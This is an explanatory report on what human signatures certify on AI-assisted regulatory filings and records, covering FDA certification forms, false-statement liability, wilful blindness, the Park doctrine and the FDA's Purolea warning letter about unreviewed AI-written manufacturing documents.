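# Human sign-off on AI-assisted regulatory filings and what the signature certifies

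## What is signed when an AI system helps write a filing

Companies in regulated industries must regularly submit filings to regulators. A filing is a document submitted as an application, a report or a declaration. For example, a drug company reports a medicine's trial results, a listed company reports its earnings, and an importer declares what is in a container. The signatory is the person who signs the filing, with a name or an electronic credential, and answers for it. Sign-off is a broader term for any act by which a person approves a document before the company files or uses it. The signature often comes with set wording, called a certification, which the signatory adopts by signing.

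Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write parts of some regulatory filings. A filing is AI-assisted if an AI system drafted, compiled, translated, classified or summarised some of it. The law still requires a human signatory, or in some cases a licensed firm, and most of that law was written well before AI models could turn tables of data into a report.

### From trial data to the regulator

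The clinical study report, the full account of a single clinical trial, is a useful example because one large company has described how it makes them. The US drug company Merck (2025), known as MSD outside the United States and Canada, announced in June 2025 that it had submitted its first live study reports written with an in-house AI platform. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025), which covers an outside test of Merck's drafting tool, describes the steps in producing a report.

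In the tool, a medical writer selects the trial's protocol (the plan of the study) and the tables, listings and figures that present its results. Rule-based software extracts the relevant values, and a language model turns them into prose, following stored instructions for each part of the report. The result is a draft in 14 sections, from synopsis to conclusions. The writer edits it, colleagues review it, and someone signs it. The company then places the report in the electronic dossier that goes to the regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is also bringing AI tools into its review of applications, according to the lawyer Rachel Turow (Turow (2026), in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*), who advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing them.

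Errors can enter at any of these steps. If the writer picks the wrong table, or the software misreads a column, the model will describe the wrong numbers fluently and consistently. The model can also make mistakes when given the right table. Resaro, the firm that tested Merck's tool, looked for invented protocol details, conclusions that the results did not support, values in the wrong order, and omissions of critical information. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch by reading, since nothing on the page looks odd. Models are also known to invent sources. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) about FDA warning letters, Joseph Morwald described references in companies' documentation that were "completely fabricated".

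Classification errors are smaller and easier to overlook, because a wrong code looks just like a right one. Drug companies have told European regulators that they use or are exploring AI to sort reports of side effects into standard medical terms, and customs declarations depend on tariff codes that determine the duty. Errors can also carry over from earlier documents. The consultancy Exponent (2026) warns that an AI summary can distort its source and that later documents, including regulatory submissions, can amplify the distortion. A reviewer who then compares the submission with the internal briefing behind it will find that the two agree, because both contain the distortion.

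How often any of this happens is much less clear. The AI Verify Foundation gives no error rate, and Resaro tested only one report, from a publicly available trial. Its testers had no direct access to the original protocol and tables, so they rebuilt the source material from the finished report. A second language model compared the first model's paragraphs with that material, and people then examined the pairs it flagged. A figure copied incorrectly from the original documents into the finished report could pass this test, and so could any error the second model missed.

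By Merck's own figures, published in a press release, the average time to produce a first draft, including full human review, fell from 180 hours to 80, and errors in categories such as data, citations and terminology fell by half. Merck does not state the original number of errors, so the reduction could be small or large. The platform can deliver a draft in as little as five minutes, so nearly all of the 80 hours must be people's time. Merck does not say how much of that time went to editing, formatting or comparing sentences with tables.

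### Filings and required records

Much of what a regulated company writes never goes to the regulator. Some of it consists of required records, which the law makes a firm keep and show to inspectors but not submit. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan drug manufacturer that had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records (the master instructions for making a product). These are required records because manufacturers must maintain them under the rules on good manufacturing practice, as DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) explains. The FDA's complaint about them arose from an inspection.

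A filing goes to a reviewer whose job is to question it, but a required record may stay in a company's system for years before an outsider opens it, if one ever does. Factory staff may be working from the record in the meantime. The signature may then be the only evidence that a person looked at the text before it came into use.

### Four acts behind one signature

A person who signs a document may be doing any of four things:

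- identifying themselves, so that others know who signed and when;
- claiming authorship of the text;
- approving it, which lets the document go out or come into use;
- vouching for its content, which means telling the recipient that the statements in it are true, or at least that the signatory believes them.

A single signature can do all four, and a reader who sees only a name cannot tell which the signatory intended. Companies separated these acts long before language models arrived, by having medical writers draft reports that other people signed. But an author who wrote a report from the tables at least knew the tables. Someone who signs as author of an AI draft may have chosen the inputs, read the result and improved the wording without tracing any number back to its source.

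The FDA's rule on electronic signatures, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11), addresses part of this problem. The agency published it in the Federal Register (1997), 25 years before ChatGPT, and it covers electronic versions of required records as well as electronic filings. Section 11.50, in the current text of eCFR's *Signature manifestations*, requires a signed electronic record to clearly show the signer's printed name, the date and time of signing, and the meaning of the signature, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". All three must also appear whenever someone displays or prints the record, so the signer's name cannot be shown without the meaning of the signature.

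The first two items settle identity. The third requires the signer to pick a label, which a bare signature on paper does not. But section 11.50 doesn't define the labels, and the words "such as" leave the list open. "Authorship" and "approval" match two of the four acts fairly well. "Responsibility" might mean vouching for every statement, or only being the manager in charge. "Review" is the vaguest, since it can mean reading a document for sense or checking its statements against their sources.

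Suppose a model drafts the safety section of a study report and puts two side effects in the wrong order of frequency. A medical writer signs for authorship, a physician for review, and a department head for approval. All three signatures can satisfy section 11.50 even if no one opened the table that shows the correct order.

It can be unclear what a signature certifies even when no AI is involved. In a question-and-answer column in the trade journal BioPharm International, a company said an auditor had complained that its documents often named up to ten reviewers without defining what each was responsible for reviewing. The company did not know how to make its signatures more precise, and the columnist acknowledged that the regulations offer little detail on how to do so.

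Newer, AI-specific guidance has not filled the gap so far. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a non-binding draft, covers models that produce data or information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI that companies use for operational efficiency, such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", provided that the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That condition could matter a good deal, since a misreported result in a study report might well affect one of the three. Where the exclusion applies, the older rules on signatures and records govern the use of a drafting model.

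### Four regimes

Who signs a filing, and what the signature certifies, depends on the regulator. In the United States, a responsible official of the drug company, or its agent, signs the application form submitted with the dossier to the FDA and certifies the dossier's data to the best of their knowledge. In the European Union, where the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates many new medicines, suitably qualified experts must prepare and sign the detailed summaries in the dossier before the company submits it.

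The chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States certify each annual and quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their certification also covers the controls behind the report. For imports, the importer or a licensed customs broker acting on the importer's behalf declares to customs what the goods are, what they are worth and where they come from. US law expects the importer to use reasonable care, meaning the effort a prudent person would make to get the declaration right. All four duties are older than generative AI.

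### How common AI drafting is

ON Semiconductor, a US chipmaker, uses generative AI to write first drafts of its quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025). Its chief financial officer, Thad Trent, is one of the two officers who must certify the filings. He described the current stage of the work as "Write the whole section for me." The company has cut its reporting cycle from ten days to eight. The same report also mentions Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), although *AI in the Financial System* (KJK, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes HPE's drafting platform as a pilot.

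For medicines, the best figures come from a 2025 survey by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) and the consultancy PwC, with more than 660 participants in 60 countries. RAPS's *Potential to performance* (2025) reports that 45% had invested in AI for regulatory work, and that half of these adopters, or a little over a fifth of all respondents, used it for drafting and quality control of the electronic dossier. Most AI work was at an early stage, with 44% describing theirs as a pilot or proof of concept and 17% reporting full implementation. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, and the survey does not separate drafting from quality control, so the share using AI for drafting may be below a fifth. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) gives no count, but reports that companies told regulators they are using or exploring generative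 AI to help draft submissions and technical documents and to answer queries.

The FDA's drug and biologics centres have received over 1,000 submissions with AI elements, an official told the conference that Eglovitch (2026) covered in *DIA*. This figure is much larger than the others in this comparison but does not belong with them, because the uses she described were in research, trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of medicines already on sale, not in writing the submissions.

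In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees corporate reporting, commissioned a survey that ran from February to April 2026 and drew 103 responses. FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting* reports that 39% of organisations were using generative AI in reporting and another 31% were piloting it. Among the 70 respondents in FRC's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026) whose organisations were using or piloting it, 61% used it to draft narrative sections. This use sounded more modest in interviews, where reporting staff spoke of first drafts, rolling last year's text forward and describing charts, and were reluctant to let a model write management's own commentary.

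Evidence from the documents themselves suggests lower use, at least in the United States. Detection software estimates whether a model wrote or heavily altered a passage. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports that informal analyses with such software found AI text in clinical trial registries and in the prepared remarks of earnings calls, but little sign of it in SEC filings. Heavy editing or text carried over from the year before might hide a model's style. Alternatively, the companies in the press may be unusual.

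In the British survey, senior staff reported AI drafting significantly less often than junior staff did. The FRC suggests that first drafts are less visible to senior teams, and that a gap may be opening between what happens inside an organisation and what its management or board knows. It also found that only 44% of companies had made human oversight mandatory, although interviewees often called such review essential. Since senior people usually sign, some of them may be signing AI-assisted text without knowing that AI was used.

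Two questions remain for each of the four regimes. The first is what the signatory vouches for, which could be the truth of the content, a review, an expert's judgement, a set of working controls, or reasonable care. The second is whether having to sign makes anyone check the document, or mainly determines who is blamed if it is wrong.

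## "True to the best of my knowledge": certifications to the FDA

A certification of truth is a signatory's statement that the contents of a document are true. Regulators seldom receive one without qualification. New Jersey Courts' *Certification*, for example, defines certifying a fact as stating that it is true "to the best of" one's knowledge. This knowledge qualifier turns a claim about the document into a claim about what the signatory knows. If a table in a drug application contains a wrong figure and the signatory doesn't know it, "this application is true" is a false statement, but "this application is true to the best of my knowledge" is not.

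Because of the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge", signatories who know less can more easily sign in good faith. The certification's value to a regulator therefore depends on whether signatories must also state that they made some effort to find out whether the submission is true.

The FDA's certifications differ on this point. Form FDA 356h goes with applications to market human drugs and biological products, and the drug regulations in the eCFR require the applicant to submit it "completed and signed". Companies applying to sell animal drugs use a different certification, found in a manual for FDA reviewers, *Certifications for New Animal Drug Submissions and Applications* (2023).

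Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification in which a firm argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The firm signs FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*. If it claims equivalence to a device in Class III, the highest-risk class, it also signs the certification in *Premarket Notification Class III Certification and Summary*.

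| | Form 356h (human drugs) | Animal drug certification | 510(k) statement | Class III certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work before signing | Data "have been reviewed" | "personally reviewed this submission (or received assurances from qualified personnel)" | None mentioned | "a reasonable search of all information known or otherwise available" |
| Knowledge qualifier | "to the best of my knowledge" | "to the best of my knowledge and belief" | "I believe to the best of my knowledge" | "to the best of my knowledge", for the summary only |
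| Claim about the content | "true and accurate" | "true, accurate, and complete" | "truthful and accurate", with no material fact omitted | Summary of known problems is "complete and accurate" |
| Who may sign | Responsible or other authorised official, including a US agent | Responsible official, including an attorney or consulting agent | Responsible person of the firm, not a consultant | Responsible person of the firm, not a consultant |
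| Criminal penalties mentioned | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of these texts mentions AI.

### Certifying a belief

The signatory of Form 356h claims that the data and information in the submission "have been reviewed" and that they are true and accurate. The qualifier "to the best of my knowledge" limits only the claim of truth. The claim of review is unqualified but conveys little, because the wording doesn't specify who did the reviewing or how. One read-through by a medical writer might satisfy it, as would a line-by-line comparison with the trial data. The signatory also doesn't certify that the application is complete, and omissions are among the errors that a drafting model makes.

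The certification in the form that BioNTech (2021) submitted for its COVID-19 vaccine differs by only one comma from the certification in an edition the FDA issued in October 2005. The FDA has since revised the form. Lachman Consultants' *Are You Using the New FDA Form 356h* (2023) describes an edition that expires on 31 March 2026, although the FDA lets applicants keep using the posted version past its expiry date. The FDA's published lists of recent changes cover matters such as orphan drug numbers and a new question about real-world evidence, but include no change to the certification.

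BioNTech's forms also show that it can be hard to tell whose knowledge the qualifier refers to. The responsible official who signed in May 2021 worked for Pfizer, BioNTech's American partner. This is allowed. FDA's *Biologics License Applications (BLAs) for CBER-Regulated Products* explains that a foreign applicant's US agent may also sign as its responsible official. The digital signature included a separate reason for signing, "I attest to the accuracy and integrity of this document", which is stronger than the printed statement because it has no qualifier.

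In August, BioNTech (2021) answered an FDA request for information and enclosed another Form 356h. The form named the same official, but someone else signed it "on behalf of applicant responsible party". A reader can't tell whether "my knowledge" meant the official's knowledge or the signer's.

The FDA probably never expected this official to check the whole application. In a request to change the form, the agency described it as serving "primarily as a checklist". The form also carries the FDA's estimate that an applicant needs 24 hours on average to complete it, including the time to gather the data. This estimate is weak evidence, since federal agencies print them routinely. But a drug application can run to tens of thousands of pages, and nobody could check one that long against its sources in 24 hours.

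The animal drug certification comes closer to requiring work from the person who signs. The signatory certifies having "personally reviewed" the submission and "determined" that it and all supporting data are true, accurate and complete. "Determined" suggests that the signatory had some basis for the conclusion. The words in brackets allow assurances from qualified personnel to replace the personal review. (Whether a model's output could count as such an assurance is a question about reliance, discussed later.) As on Form 356h, the qualifier limits only the claim of truth, not the claim about the review. Someone who neither read the submission nor received assurances would be making a false statement even if every figure were correct.

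The manual describes this certification in stronger terms than the certification itself uses. It tells reviewers that by signing, "the sponsor guarantees" that the submission contains true, accurate and complete information. A guarantee is broken if the information is wrong, regardless of what anyone believed, but the signatory certifies the information only to the best of their knowledge and belief.

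The manual doesn't say that the company gives the guarantee and the individual only the belief, a distinction that might reconcile the two wordings, and it names the sponsor as one of those who may sign. It justifies the stronger word by saying that reviewers "rely on the accuracy of the submitted data", which is a good reason to want a guarantee but doesn't create one. A manual for FDA staff cannot add to what a person signed, so the narrower text should prevail in any dispute about the signatory's honesty. The FDA reviewed the manual in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and decided that it needed no substantive edits.

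Under the manual, FDA reviewers check within the first few days whether the certification is missing, incomplete or inconsistent with the attached files. They may ask the company to correct it, but not for a missing trademark symbol. The manual has no step for asking how the signatory reviewed the submission or who gave the assurances.

The 510(k) statement certifies little more than the signatory's belief. The signatory certifies a belief, "to the best of my knowledge", that the data are truthful and accurate, but does not claim to have reviewed them. The statement is stricter than Form 356h in two other respects. It covers omissions, although only of facts that the signatory believes to be material, and someone from the firm must sign it, even if an outside consultant wrote the whole notification.

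A knowledge qualifier makes sense when the facts are outside the applicant's control. The drug statute in the U.S. Code includes one for certain patent certifications, which the applicant makes "to the best of his knowledge" and as a matter of opinion. Other companies may own those patents, and lawyers can disagree about what they cover. This reasoning doesn't apply to the applicant's own trial data, which the company holds and can check.

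### Certifying an act

In the Class III certification, the signatory first states that they "have conducted a reasonable search" of the information available about the types and causes of safety and effectiveness problems reported for the device. The signatory also claims to be aware of the kinds of problems to which the device is susceptible. They then state a belief that the attached summary of those problems is complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge. The firm must attach the data, bibliography or other citations on which the summary is based.

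An outsider can test a claim to have made a reasonable search. A search leaves records, such as the databases used, the terms entered and the dates, and an investigator can ask to see them. Whether the search was reasonable also doesn't depend on what the signatory believes, so a person who ran one careless query may sincerely believe it was enough and still be wrong. A claim to sincerely believe that a document is true is harder to test, because the belief leaves no record and the only way to disprove the claim is to show what the signatory was thinking.

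The certification covers only reported problems with one type of device, not the firm's own test results, and few Class III devices can still use the 510(k) route. But similar wording can cover an entire document. In New York Rural Water Association's *Certification Statement*, which follows the text used for federal water pollution permits, the signatory certifies that staff prepared the document under the signatory's "direction or supervision". The signatory's belief in its accuracy rests on "my inquiry" of the people who gathered the information. The certification is still limited to what the signatory knows, but someone who made no inquiries could not honestly sign it.

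### What a false certification risks

The criminal statute named on Form 356h is section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code. The Department of Justice's *False Statements* explains that it applies to anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a false statement about a material fact in any matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. FDA's *Exporter's Certification Statement* (2024) gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and its warning covers false statements on any document submitted to the agency. The offence therefore depends on the statement, not the signature, so an unsigned table can contain a criminal falsehood, and a medical writer who invents a figure can be guilty even if someone else signs. For the signatory, the signature adds a further statement, the certification itself, and proves who made it.

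An honest mistake is not a crime under section 1001. The jury instruction disputed on appeal in *United States v. William Byron* distinguished knowledge from "inadvertence, mistake, carelessness" and other innocent reasons. Wilful blindness falls between carelessness and lying; a person suspects the truth and deliberately avoids learning it. Courts treat this as knowledge, since otherwise an executive could escape liability by telling staff never to report bad news.

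The line between wilful blindness and recklessness has shifted over time. The Department of Justice's *Knowingly and Willfully*, an archived guide for prosecutors, says that either reckless disregard for the truth or a conscious effort to avoid it can be a basis for knowledge. One sentence in the guide rules out ignorance as an excuse "when the means of ascertaining truthfulness are available". Read literally, this would cover almost anyone who failed to look up a reference.

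The courts have mostly been more careful. In *United States v. Squires* (1971), the Second Circuit found an error in jury instructions that did not require the defendant to have consciously avoided learning what a form said. But according to LexPlug's *United States v. Robert Sarantos and Constantine Makris*, the same court soon accepted a looser instruction that allowed the jury to find knowledge from reckless disregard "or" a conscious effort to avoid the truth.

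The Supreme Court set a stricter test more recently, in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). To be wilfully blind, a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so recklessness is not enough. *Global-Tech* was a patent case, but courts have widely used its test in criminal cases.

The archived guide's reading of "willfully" as little more than "deliberately" is also out of date. In 2014 the Justice Department accepted that the defendant must also have known, at least in a general sense, that the conduct was unlawful. The warnings on Form 356h and in the animal drug certification help a prosecutor prove this, because they make it hard for the signatory to deny having been told that a wilful falsehood is a crime. The 510(k) statement has no such warning. A person convicted of a felony for conduct relating to the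 approval of a drug is also debarred, which means they cannot work for drug applicants. The signatory of the animal drug certification must confirm that no debarred person worked on the submission.

Even if nobody lied, the FDA can stop the scientific review of a company's pending applications while it establishes whether their data are reliable. It does this under its application integrity policy, which it adopted in 1991 after a scandal over bribery and false data in the generic drug industry. The policy covers untrue statements of material fact, and the agency's procedures extend it to patterns of errors caused by negligence or poor working methods. To have the review resumed, the company normally has to commission an outside audit and carry out a plan of correction. In 2009 the FDA applied the policy to a factory of the Indian company Ranbaxy, after concluding that the plant had falsified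 data, and halted the review of applications that depended on the plant. Separately, FDA regulations allow the agency to refuse a drug application that contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

These measures apply to the application and the company, so a knowledge qualifier doesn't protect against them. Device firms are in much the same position. FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* tells them to look closely at outside laboratories' results and catch any that are "improbable or impossible on their face". RAPS's *FDA warns industry about potential data integrity* reports that the agency has sometimes been unable to reach a decision on a device because of unreliable data. The firm then has no clearance to sell the device, even if its signatory was honest.

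Liability under the Park doctrine depends on a person's position in the company. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, when FDA inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. He had delegated sanitation to others. In *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and a $250 fine because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to. The government didn't have to prove that he took part in it or intended it. An officer can argue in defence that he was powerless to prevent a violation, but not knowing about it isn't a defence in itself. For a first offence without intent to defraud, the maximum prison term is one year.

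The doctrine applies to offences under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, such as shipping an adulterated or misbranded drug. Poor manufacturing controls make a drug legally adulterated, so AI-written production records like those in the Purolea warning letter can matter to senior officers who never saw them. The Act's list of prohibited acts does not include making a false statement in a human drug application as such.

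Congress has put some other false statements on the list. One is a knowingly false certification about clinical trial registration, a certification for which the FDA created Form 3674. Another is a materially false or misleading report about a device, and that provision does not state that the person must have known the report was false. Since the Act describes a 510(k) as a report to the agency, an officer of a device firm may be more exposed to liability for a false submission than an officer of a drug company.

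### A study that does not exist

Suppose a language model drafts the clinical summary for a new drug. One sentence reports that an earlier trial found no liver damage in patients over 75, and cites a journal article by authors, title and year. Neither the trial nor the article exists. The responsible official reads the whole summary, finds the sentence plausible and signs without looking up the article.

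The official has probably certified nothing false on Form 356h, even though the submission contains an untrue statement. Somebody reviewed the data and information, if reading counts as review, and the official knew of nothing wrong. The FDA could argue that reading that didn't cover the references was not a review. But the form doesn't define "review", and a prosecutor would have difficulty building a criminal case on one meaning of an ambiguous term.

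If the product were a drug for dogs, the official would have claimed to have "determined" that the submission and its supporting data were true. That claim is harder to defend, because reading a citation shows only that it looks like one. The official might instead point to an assurance from the medical writer who ran the model. If the writer had given one, the official's statement about it would be true even if the writer hadn't checked the article either. In a 510(k), the official would need only a sincere belief, which a fluent and plausible summary is quite likely to produce.

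The Class III certification gives a different result. If the invented article appeared in the summary of known problems with a device, the official would have certified that they had searched for information about those problems, when reading a model's draft is not a search. Even if the official had asked the model to search, a reasonable search presumably includes opening the articles it finds, which is impossible if an article doesn't exist. The official would also know what they had done. They might still have honestly thought that asking the model was enough, but a prosecutor could disprove that much more easily than prove that the official secretly doubted one citation among hundreds.

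Section 1001 would probably not apply to the official who signed Form 356h, because failing to look something up is carelessness. That would change if the company's reference software had flagged the article as impossible to find and the official had told staff to leave it alone until after the submission date. Those facts would suggest a high probability of falsehood and a deliberate step to avoid confirming it.

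A signatory who knows only that language models sometimes invent references is a harder case. As the problem becomes better known, signatories will be less able to claim that the possibility never occurred to them. But under *Global-Tech* the prosecutor would have to prove that the signatory believed this particular citation was probably false, and knowing that some AI citations are false is not enough to show that. The false statement must also be material, meaning capable of influencing the FDA's decision. A false claim about liver damage in older patients is very likely material, but an invented source for the number of people with the disease might not be.

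The company would be in trouble before the official. A reviewer who couldn't find the article would have found an untrue statement, and if it was material, the FDA could refuse the application regardless of what anyone believed. Stopping the review of the company's other applications would be a drastic response to one bad reference, so the agency would more likely start by asking for an explanation. But if the explanation revealed that the same model had drafted summaries for five other products and nobody had checked those references either, the FDA would have reason to suspect a pattern of errors caused by a poor working method.

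The Park doctrine would apply only if the error led to an offence under the Act. For instance, the company might carry the false claim about older patients from the summary into the drug's labelling and then ship the drug. A prosecutor could then charge an officer who had the authority to prevent the offence, and would not need the signature on Form 356h. The regulatory official who read the summary and signed the form might have had no authority over labelling or shipments, while a chief executive who did could be guilty without having opened the summary or known that a model wrote it.

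## Human review of AI-written documents: the FDA's duty on quality units

The signatory of Form 356h certifies that the data are true and mentions review only in passing. In drug manufacturing, review is a separate legal duty. A company can breach it even if the document is entirely correct, because the duty concerns what people did before the document came into use. A company should also be able to meet the duty when the document contains an error, since a competent reviewer can do the work properly and still miss one.

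One reason for a separate duty is that manufacturing documents consist largely of instructions and limits, which are neither true nor false. Nobody can certify that "Mix for 20 minutes" is true, but a company can have someone who understands the process decide whether the instruction is suitable before staff follow it.

A drug is legally adulterated if its manufacture falls short of current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), so the penalty can apply even if the FDA doesn't show that any tablet or tube of cream was defective.

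### The Purolea letter

FDA inspectors visited Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. According to the FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026), the company told the inspectors it had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and master records to help it comply with FDA regulations.

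The FDA cited the company for failing to review these documents, a violation of section 211.22(c) of its current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) regulations. The agency wrote that a firm that uses AI to help create documents must review them "to ensure they were accurate and actually compliant with CGMP". It did not point to a wrong figure or a bad instruction in any of the company's AI-written documents.

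The inspectors also found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without process validation, which means gathering evidence that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. When told of this, the owner replied that they had not known of the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. The FDA recorded the exchange as an example of overreliance on AI.

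This failure is harder to prevent than the first because a reviewer can check an AI-written procedure at any time but cannot check advice that an agent never gave. Comparing the agent's output with the regulation might not have helped much either, because section 211.100, which the FDA cited as the source of the duty to validate, does not contain the word "validation". It requires written procedures "designed to assure" that drugs have the quality they are supposed to have, and the FDA reads the duty into those words. Section 211.110 comes closer, with a requirement to "validate the performance" of processes that could make the product vary. A reviewer would probably have noticed the gap only if they already knew about process validation.

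Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote to it. If it starts again and uses AI for CGMP work, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent. The quality unit, which the regulations call the quality control unit, approves or rejects a drug manufacturer's materials, procedures and finished products. The FDA's instruction is broader than section 211.22(c), which covers procedures and specifications but not recommendations.

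The letter is a narrow precedent because the FDA could have found Purolea's drugs adulterated without mentioning AI. Inspectors had found insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that opened directly onto the manufacturing area. Purolea had released products without testing them for microbes, had not tested its ingredients adequately, and had accepted suppliers' certificates without establishing that they were reliable. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before products were released. The FDA also considered the shingles and herpes products to be unapproved new drugs.

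A warning letter is also only the FDA's own account of the violations, with a request for a reply within 15 working days. No court has tested this one. The letter shows that the FDA will treat unreviewed AI documents as a breach of existing rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how the agency would treat a well-run company whose quality unit had skimmed and signed the same documents. The FDA did not mention whether anyone at Purolea had signed the documents.

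Finally, the AI-written documents were required records, not filings. The manufacturing regulations don't govern how a company writes a clinical study report, so the Purolea letter doesn't establish a duty to review one. Required records and filings overlap a little, because a new drug application normally includes the proposed master production record.

### The older rules behind the letter

The FDA wrote to Purolea under regulations that it first published in 1978 and has since amended only in parts, so it did not need a new rule on AI. eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* contains several duties that could apply to a document written by a model, and these duties require different acts.

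| Section | Document | Required act | Who must act | Cited in the letter's AI passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 211.22(c) | Procedures and specifications that affect the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity | Approve or reject | Quality unit | Yes |
| 211.100(a) | Production and process control procedures | Draft, review and approve; then review and approve again | Relevant departments; then the quality unit | Yes |
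| 211.186(a) | Master production and control records | Prepare and sign; then independently check and sign | One person; then a second person | No |
| 211.188(a) | Copy of the master record in each batch record | Check for accuracy, date and sign | Not specified | No |
| 211.68(b) | Formulas, records and data going into or out of a computer system | Check for accuracy | Not specified | No |

The FDA accused Purolea of failing to review its documents, but section 211.22(c) doesn't contain the word "review". It makes the quality unit responsible for "approving or rejecting" procedures and specifications (eCFR, *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*). The word appears in paragraph (a), under which the unit reviews production records "to assure that no errors have occurred".

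A company could therefore argue, though weakly, that its quality unit complied with paragraph (c) by approving an AI-written procedure that nobody in the unit had read. An approval by someone who hasn't looked at the document is hardly a decision about it, and section 211.100(a) separately requires the unit to review production procedures as well as approve them. The FDA cited both provisions when it told Purolea what to do in future. In the letter, the FDA applied an old duty to AI output and spelled out that the reviewer must be human, which nobody had much reason to specify in 1978.

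### Who prepared a record that a model wrote?

A master production and control record includes the weight of each ingredient, the expected yield, and complete instructions for manufacturing, sampling and testing. Under the eCFR's *§ 211.186 Master production and control records*, one person must prepare, date and sign it, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it. The section requires full handwritten signatures, although Part 11 allows electronic equivalents.

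It is unclear who has "prepared" a record that a model wrote. If preparing means composing the text, then no person prepared it, and the record can't satisfy the rule however good it is. The FDA evidently isn't that strict, since it told Purolea how to use AI "as an aid in document creation" instead of telling it to stop. A more workable reading is that the preparer is the person who supplied the content, corrected the draft and took responsibility for the result.

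On this reading, an engineer who gives a model the formula, batch size and equipment list to put into the company's format has prepared the record in any ordinary sense. Someone who asks an agent to write a master record for a skin cream and signs the result has done very little of the preparation. The regulation has no test to distinguish the two cases, and the signature would look the same in both.

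Section 211.186 requires a person to prepare the record and "a second person" to check it, so a company can't count the model as the preparer and have one employee check its work. Section 211.68(c) supports this reading. Since 2008 it has allowed automated equipment to replace one of two people in certain operations, such as adding ingredients or calculating yields, as long as one person checks that the equipment did the job properly, but it doesn't list section 211.186. The second person could probably come from the quality unit, so two people may be enough for the whole process. A company with only one qualified person would need outside help, even if it used a model.

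Two signatures provide less assurance if both people rely on the same source. Suppose the preparer asks the model whether the weights it gave are correct, and the checker then asks it again. Both sign, but neither has compared the weights with the formula. The regulation doesn't define "independently", but the most natural meaning is that the checker works from the formula and the process data, and doesn't simply accept the preparer's word or the model's output.

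Section 211.186 also requires the company to have a written procedure for preparing master records and to follow it. If the procedure assigns the drafting to a process engineer and a model does it instead, the company is in breach even if the record contains no errors. Agents that can edit files raise a similar problem, because section 211.68(b) requires controls to ensure that only authorised personnel change master records.

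Checking the master record is especially important because its errors are copied into every batch record. The eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* requires each batch record to contain an accurate reproduction of the master, which someone has checked, dated and signed. That person compares the copy with the master but does not have to ask where the master's figures came from. If a model put the wrong weight into the master, the signature on each batch record would confirm only that staff copied that weight correctly.

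### What the 2025 draft guidance leaves out

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in regulatory decisions sets out seven steps for deciding whether to trust a model that produces data about a drug. The company defines the question the model will help to answer and the model's exact role, then assesses the risk of that use. It plans, carries out and documents an assessment of whether the model is credible in that role, then decides whether the model is adequate. Henderson explains in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that a model flagging manufacturing anomalies for a person to look at might need only light validation. The same model might need a full independent assessment if its output supported a claim about clinical safety.

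The draft excludes AI that merely helps to write a submission, but a responsible official who signs Form 356h certifies the same things whether a person or a model wrote the text. The draft gives the company no reason to assess the model's credibility, so the official may have no such assessment to consult. In that case, the main protection against the model's errors is whatever review the company chooses to do.

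The exclusion is also somewhat circular. It applies only if the drafting doesn't affect safety, quality or the reliability of study results, and whether it does depends on whether someone catches the model's mistakes. A company can therefore be confident that its drafting tool falls outside the guidance only if its human review is good, but the seven steps cover how to assess models, not how people should review drafts. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure whether the guidance applies to ask early.

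Purolea's use of AI might well have fallen within the scope of the FDA's draft guidance. In a footnote, the FDA defines regulatory decision-making to include actions that companies take to comply with manufacturing practice, and its examples of AI use include helping to select manufacturing conditions. An agent that chooses a drug's specification could clearly affect quality, while a model that only formats a specification set by engineers is closer to the drafting exclusion. The FDA didn't mention the draft guidance in its letter to Purolea and didn't need to, because the regulations, unlike the guidance, are binding.

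The FDA does not appear to have finalised the guidance. The drug centre's web page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, still describes it as a draft, and Henderson notes that it was still a draft more than a year after the comment period closed in April 2025. A final version would also be non-binding. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes the departures of the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer, which leave the timing of further AI policy uncertain. The acting commissioner has said that AI remains a top priority.

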